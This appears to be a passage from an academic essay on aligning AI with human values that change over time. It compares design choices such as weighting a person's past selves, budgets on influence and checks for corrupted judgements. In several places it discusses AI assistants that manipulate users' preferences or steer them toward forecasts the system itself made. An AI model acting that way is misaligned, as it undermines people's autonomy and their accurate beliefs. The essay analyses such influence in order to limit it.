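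In the choice between the two camera plans, the judge with a weight of 0.7 on privacy prefers X by 0.10, and her later self, with a weight of 0.5, prefers Y by the same amount. If α is the earlier self's share, the lead of X is

0.10α − 0.10(1 − α) = 0.20α − 0.10.

The city should therefore choose X only if the earlier self gets more than half of the weight.

Pettigrew argues that people can have reason to give weight to values they have abandoned. In his example, Blandine spent years practising music and gave up time with friends to play in a band. Two weeks ago she lost interest, and she now wants to study physics. She has a place at university partly because her past selves worked hard at school to support their musical plans. Pettigrew compares her to a woman whose grandmother made sacrifices for her and hoped she would go to university. It would be reasonable for the woman to consider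 her grandmother's wishes, and he thinks Blandine has a similar reason to consider those of her past selves. He also makes the stronger claim that people who have justly benefited from certain sacrifices by their past selves are obliged to give some weight to those selves' preferences.

Pettigrew's argument does not extend easily to all value change. An Overseer who used to dislike face recognition may have made no sacrifice for that opinion, in which case her earlier self has no claim under the argument. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) raises two further objections to aggregating a person's selves: it is hard to decide how much weight to give past, present and future selves, and aggregation overlooks the practical unity that makes someone a single person.

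The choice of weights can matter a great deal. Suppose someone held one view for twenty years and changed her mind last week. If every past year counts equally, her new view will not outweigh the old one for another twenty years. If future years count too, and she is likely to keep the new view for forty, it outweighs the old one immediately. But an AI system would have to forecast her views over those forty years, and a system that also advises her could help make its forecast come true.

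Averaging across a judge's different selves reduces the effect of a sudden change but does not identify its cause. If a slanted briefing misled the judge, the misled self still has a share in the decision unless somebody knows about the briefing and sets that self's weight to zero.

### Limits on how an assistant may change its user

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, think that Carroll and colleagues' ParetoUD is too cautious because it will often recommend doing nothing. AI systems influence people whatever designers intend, they argue, so designers should decide which kinds of influence to allow. They divide preferences into four layers: immediate wants, practical goals, commitments that form part of someone's identity, and abstract values. An AI system would then improve a person's wellbeing, as far as it can estimate it, while respecting five constraints:

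- **Inner coherence:** it should not set the layers against each other, for example by helping someone earn more for their family in a way that leaves no time for the family.
- **Reflective endorsement:** the person should still approve of what happened when they look back at the end.
- **Bounded influence:** it should not change the person's preferences too much or too fast.
- **Epistemic integrity:** it should not make the person's factual beliefs less accurate.
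- **Empowerment under uncertainty:** the less certain it is about what the person wants, the more it should keep their options open.

Reflective endorsement on its own has the weakness of final reward, because Bob the conspiracy theorist would happily approve of his own conversion. The limit on influence is there to prevent this. Let Δₜ be the distance at time t between the preferences that the person would be expected to have with the AI system and those they would have under some baseline. The constraint is

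Δ₀ + Δ₁ + … + Δ_T ≤ B, with Δₜ ≤ δ at every step,

where B is a total budget and δ the largest permitted distance at any one time. The baseline does not have to be inaction. For a system that teaches, it could be a human tutor, which would permit the changes that people normally expect from education.

A lasting change uses more of the budget than a short-lived one of the same size, whatever the quality of the influence. Suppose an assistant gives a user an accurate account of a data leak, and her weight on privacy rises permanently from 0.60 to 0.65. If it would otherwise have stayed at 0.60, this uses 0.05 of the budget in every step. With B = 2, the budget runs out after 40 steps, although her weight has not changed since the first. A manipulative message that shifts her weight by 0.05 for ten steps and then wears off uses only 0.50. Counting only new movement in each step would avoid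 this problem, but an assistant could then move someone a very long way in small steps unless the total had its own limit.

The epistemic integrity rule comes closest to separating corruption from reasoned revision. The manufacturer left every complaint about its equipment out of its briefing, which probably gave the Overseer a less accurate idea of how often the equipment fails. An assistant that wrote such a briefing would break the rule even if every sentence in it were true. The rule does not cover influence that doesn't change factual beliefs, such as making face recognition so familiar that someone gradually stops objecting to it. Kanwal and Tran deliberately limit the rule to factual errors and exclude moral disagreement.

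They present their constraints as one possible set and leave the distances, tolerances and baselines for others to choose. They report no experiments. They acknowledge that a baseline without intervention is unsuitable when someone's existing preferences come from addiction or discrimination, because helping that person might require a large change.

### Finding out why an answer changed

The designs would treat the Overseer's new yes in different ways, depending on its cause:

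| Design | Reasoned revision | Value drift | Value corruption | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular realignment | Copies it | Copies it | Copies it | Averages it out if there are enough answers |
| Forecasting the trend | Copies and extends it | Copies and extends it | Copies and extends it | Enlarges it |
| Initial judgement only | Ignores it | Ignores it | Ignores later corruption but keeps any present at the start | Keeps the noise from the first collection |
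| ParetoUD | Acts on it only if no other possible self objects | Same | Same, and the manipulated self can object too | May mistake it for another self |
| Weighted average of selves | Follows it partly | Follows it partly | Follows it partly | Averages it out |
| Limits on influence | Restricts it if the AI system caused it | Same | Same, with an extra rule against factual distortion | Largely ignores it |

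Apart from the rule about factual accuracy, none of these designs treats corruption differently from reasoned revision. To tell the two apart, designers need to know why people's values changed, and the most obvious way to find out is to ask them. Keswani and colleagues argue that when a person's preferences differ, the reason for the difference should determine which ones an AI system learns. If people are still working out what they think, designers should show them more cases and wait for well-formed preferences.

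Explanations alone are weak evidence, since the participants in Hall and colleagues' clipboard experiment fluently defended opinions they had never given. But designers can check a reason by using it to predict other answers. Suppose the Overseer says that a camera at the gate is no different from a guard comparing her face with her passport. If that is her real reason, she should accept a camera that checks identity cards at an office entrance, and still object to one that scans people in the street, where no guard would ask for a passport. If she has instead got used to unlocking her phone with her face, her answers might depend more on how familiar each device feels. Designers could ask about the new cases a few weeks later, without reminding her of the reason, and see which explanation fits her answers better. No published experiment has tried this with an amplification or debate system.

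To detect corruption, designers could show her what the briefing left out and ask whether she would still say yes. This check is easier in amplification and debate than in ordinary life, because designers can keep every message that the Overseer or judge reads. They could also give the original briefing to one group of new people and a complete one to another, then compare the answers. This would avoid asking her to admit that a company had misled her, but it would measure the briefing's usual effect rather than its effect on her.

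Noise is easier to deal with. Designers could have the system adopt a changed answer only after the person repeats it in a second session. If someone with a settled opinion gives the opposite answer 10% of the time by chance, and the errors are independent, the rate of false changes falls from 10% to 1%. For someone who wavers and gives the other answer 40% of the time, it falls only to 16%. The rule would delay real revisions by one session, and it would not filter out drift or lasting corruption.

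Giving more weight to recent answers is simpler, and amounts to raising p in the lag formula for amplification. But recency isn't evidence of quality, since the later answers in the kidney studies could reflect either learning or fatigue. Relying heavily on recent answers would also let an outsider who wanted to influence the system concentrate on the days before the next collection. It would be safer to update facts quickly and moral weights slowly, with a faster route for changes that pass the checks on reasons and briefings.

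Developers can also write down the principles they want a model to follow, as Anthropic does in its constitution and OpenAI does in its Model Spec. Kanwal and Tran count constitutional approaches among the methods that bring in more people's values without explicitly dealing with how values change. Still, a written text gives some protection against unnoticed change. If annotators gradually get used to face recognition, a rule against using it without consent stays in force until somebody edits it, and the editors can record their reasons and invite objections. But good changes also have to wait for an edit, and the editors' own values can drift or the editors can come under pressure.

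A rule can also change in practice while its wording stays the same. A model has to interpret phrases such as "respect people's privacy", and after retraining on newer judgements it may no longer classify a shared location as private. To catch this, developers could keep a fixed set of cases, have the old and new models apply the same rule to them, and ask people to examine every case where the verdict changed.
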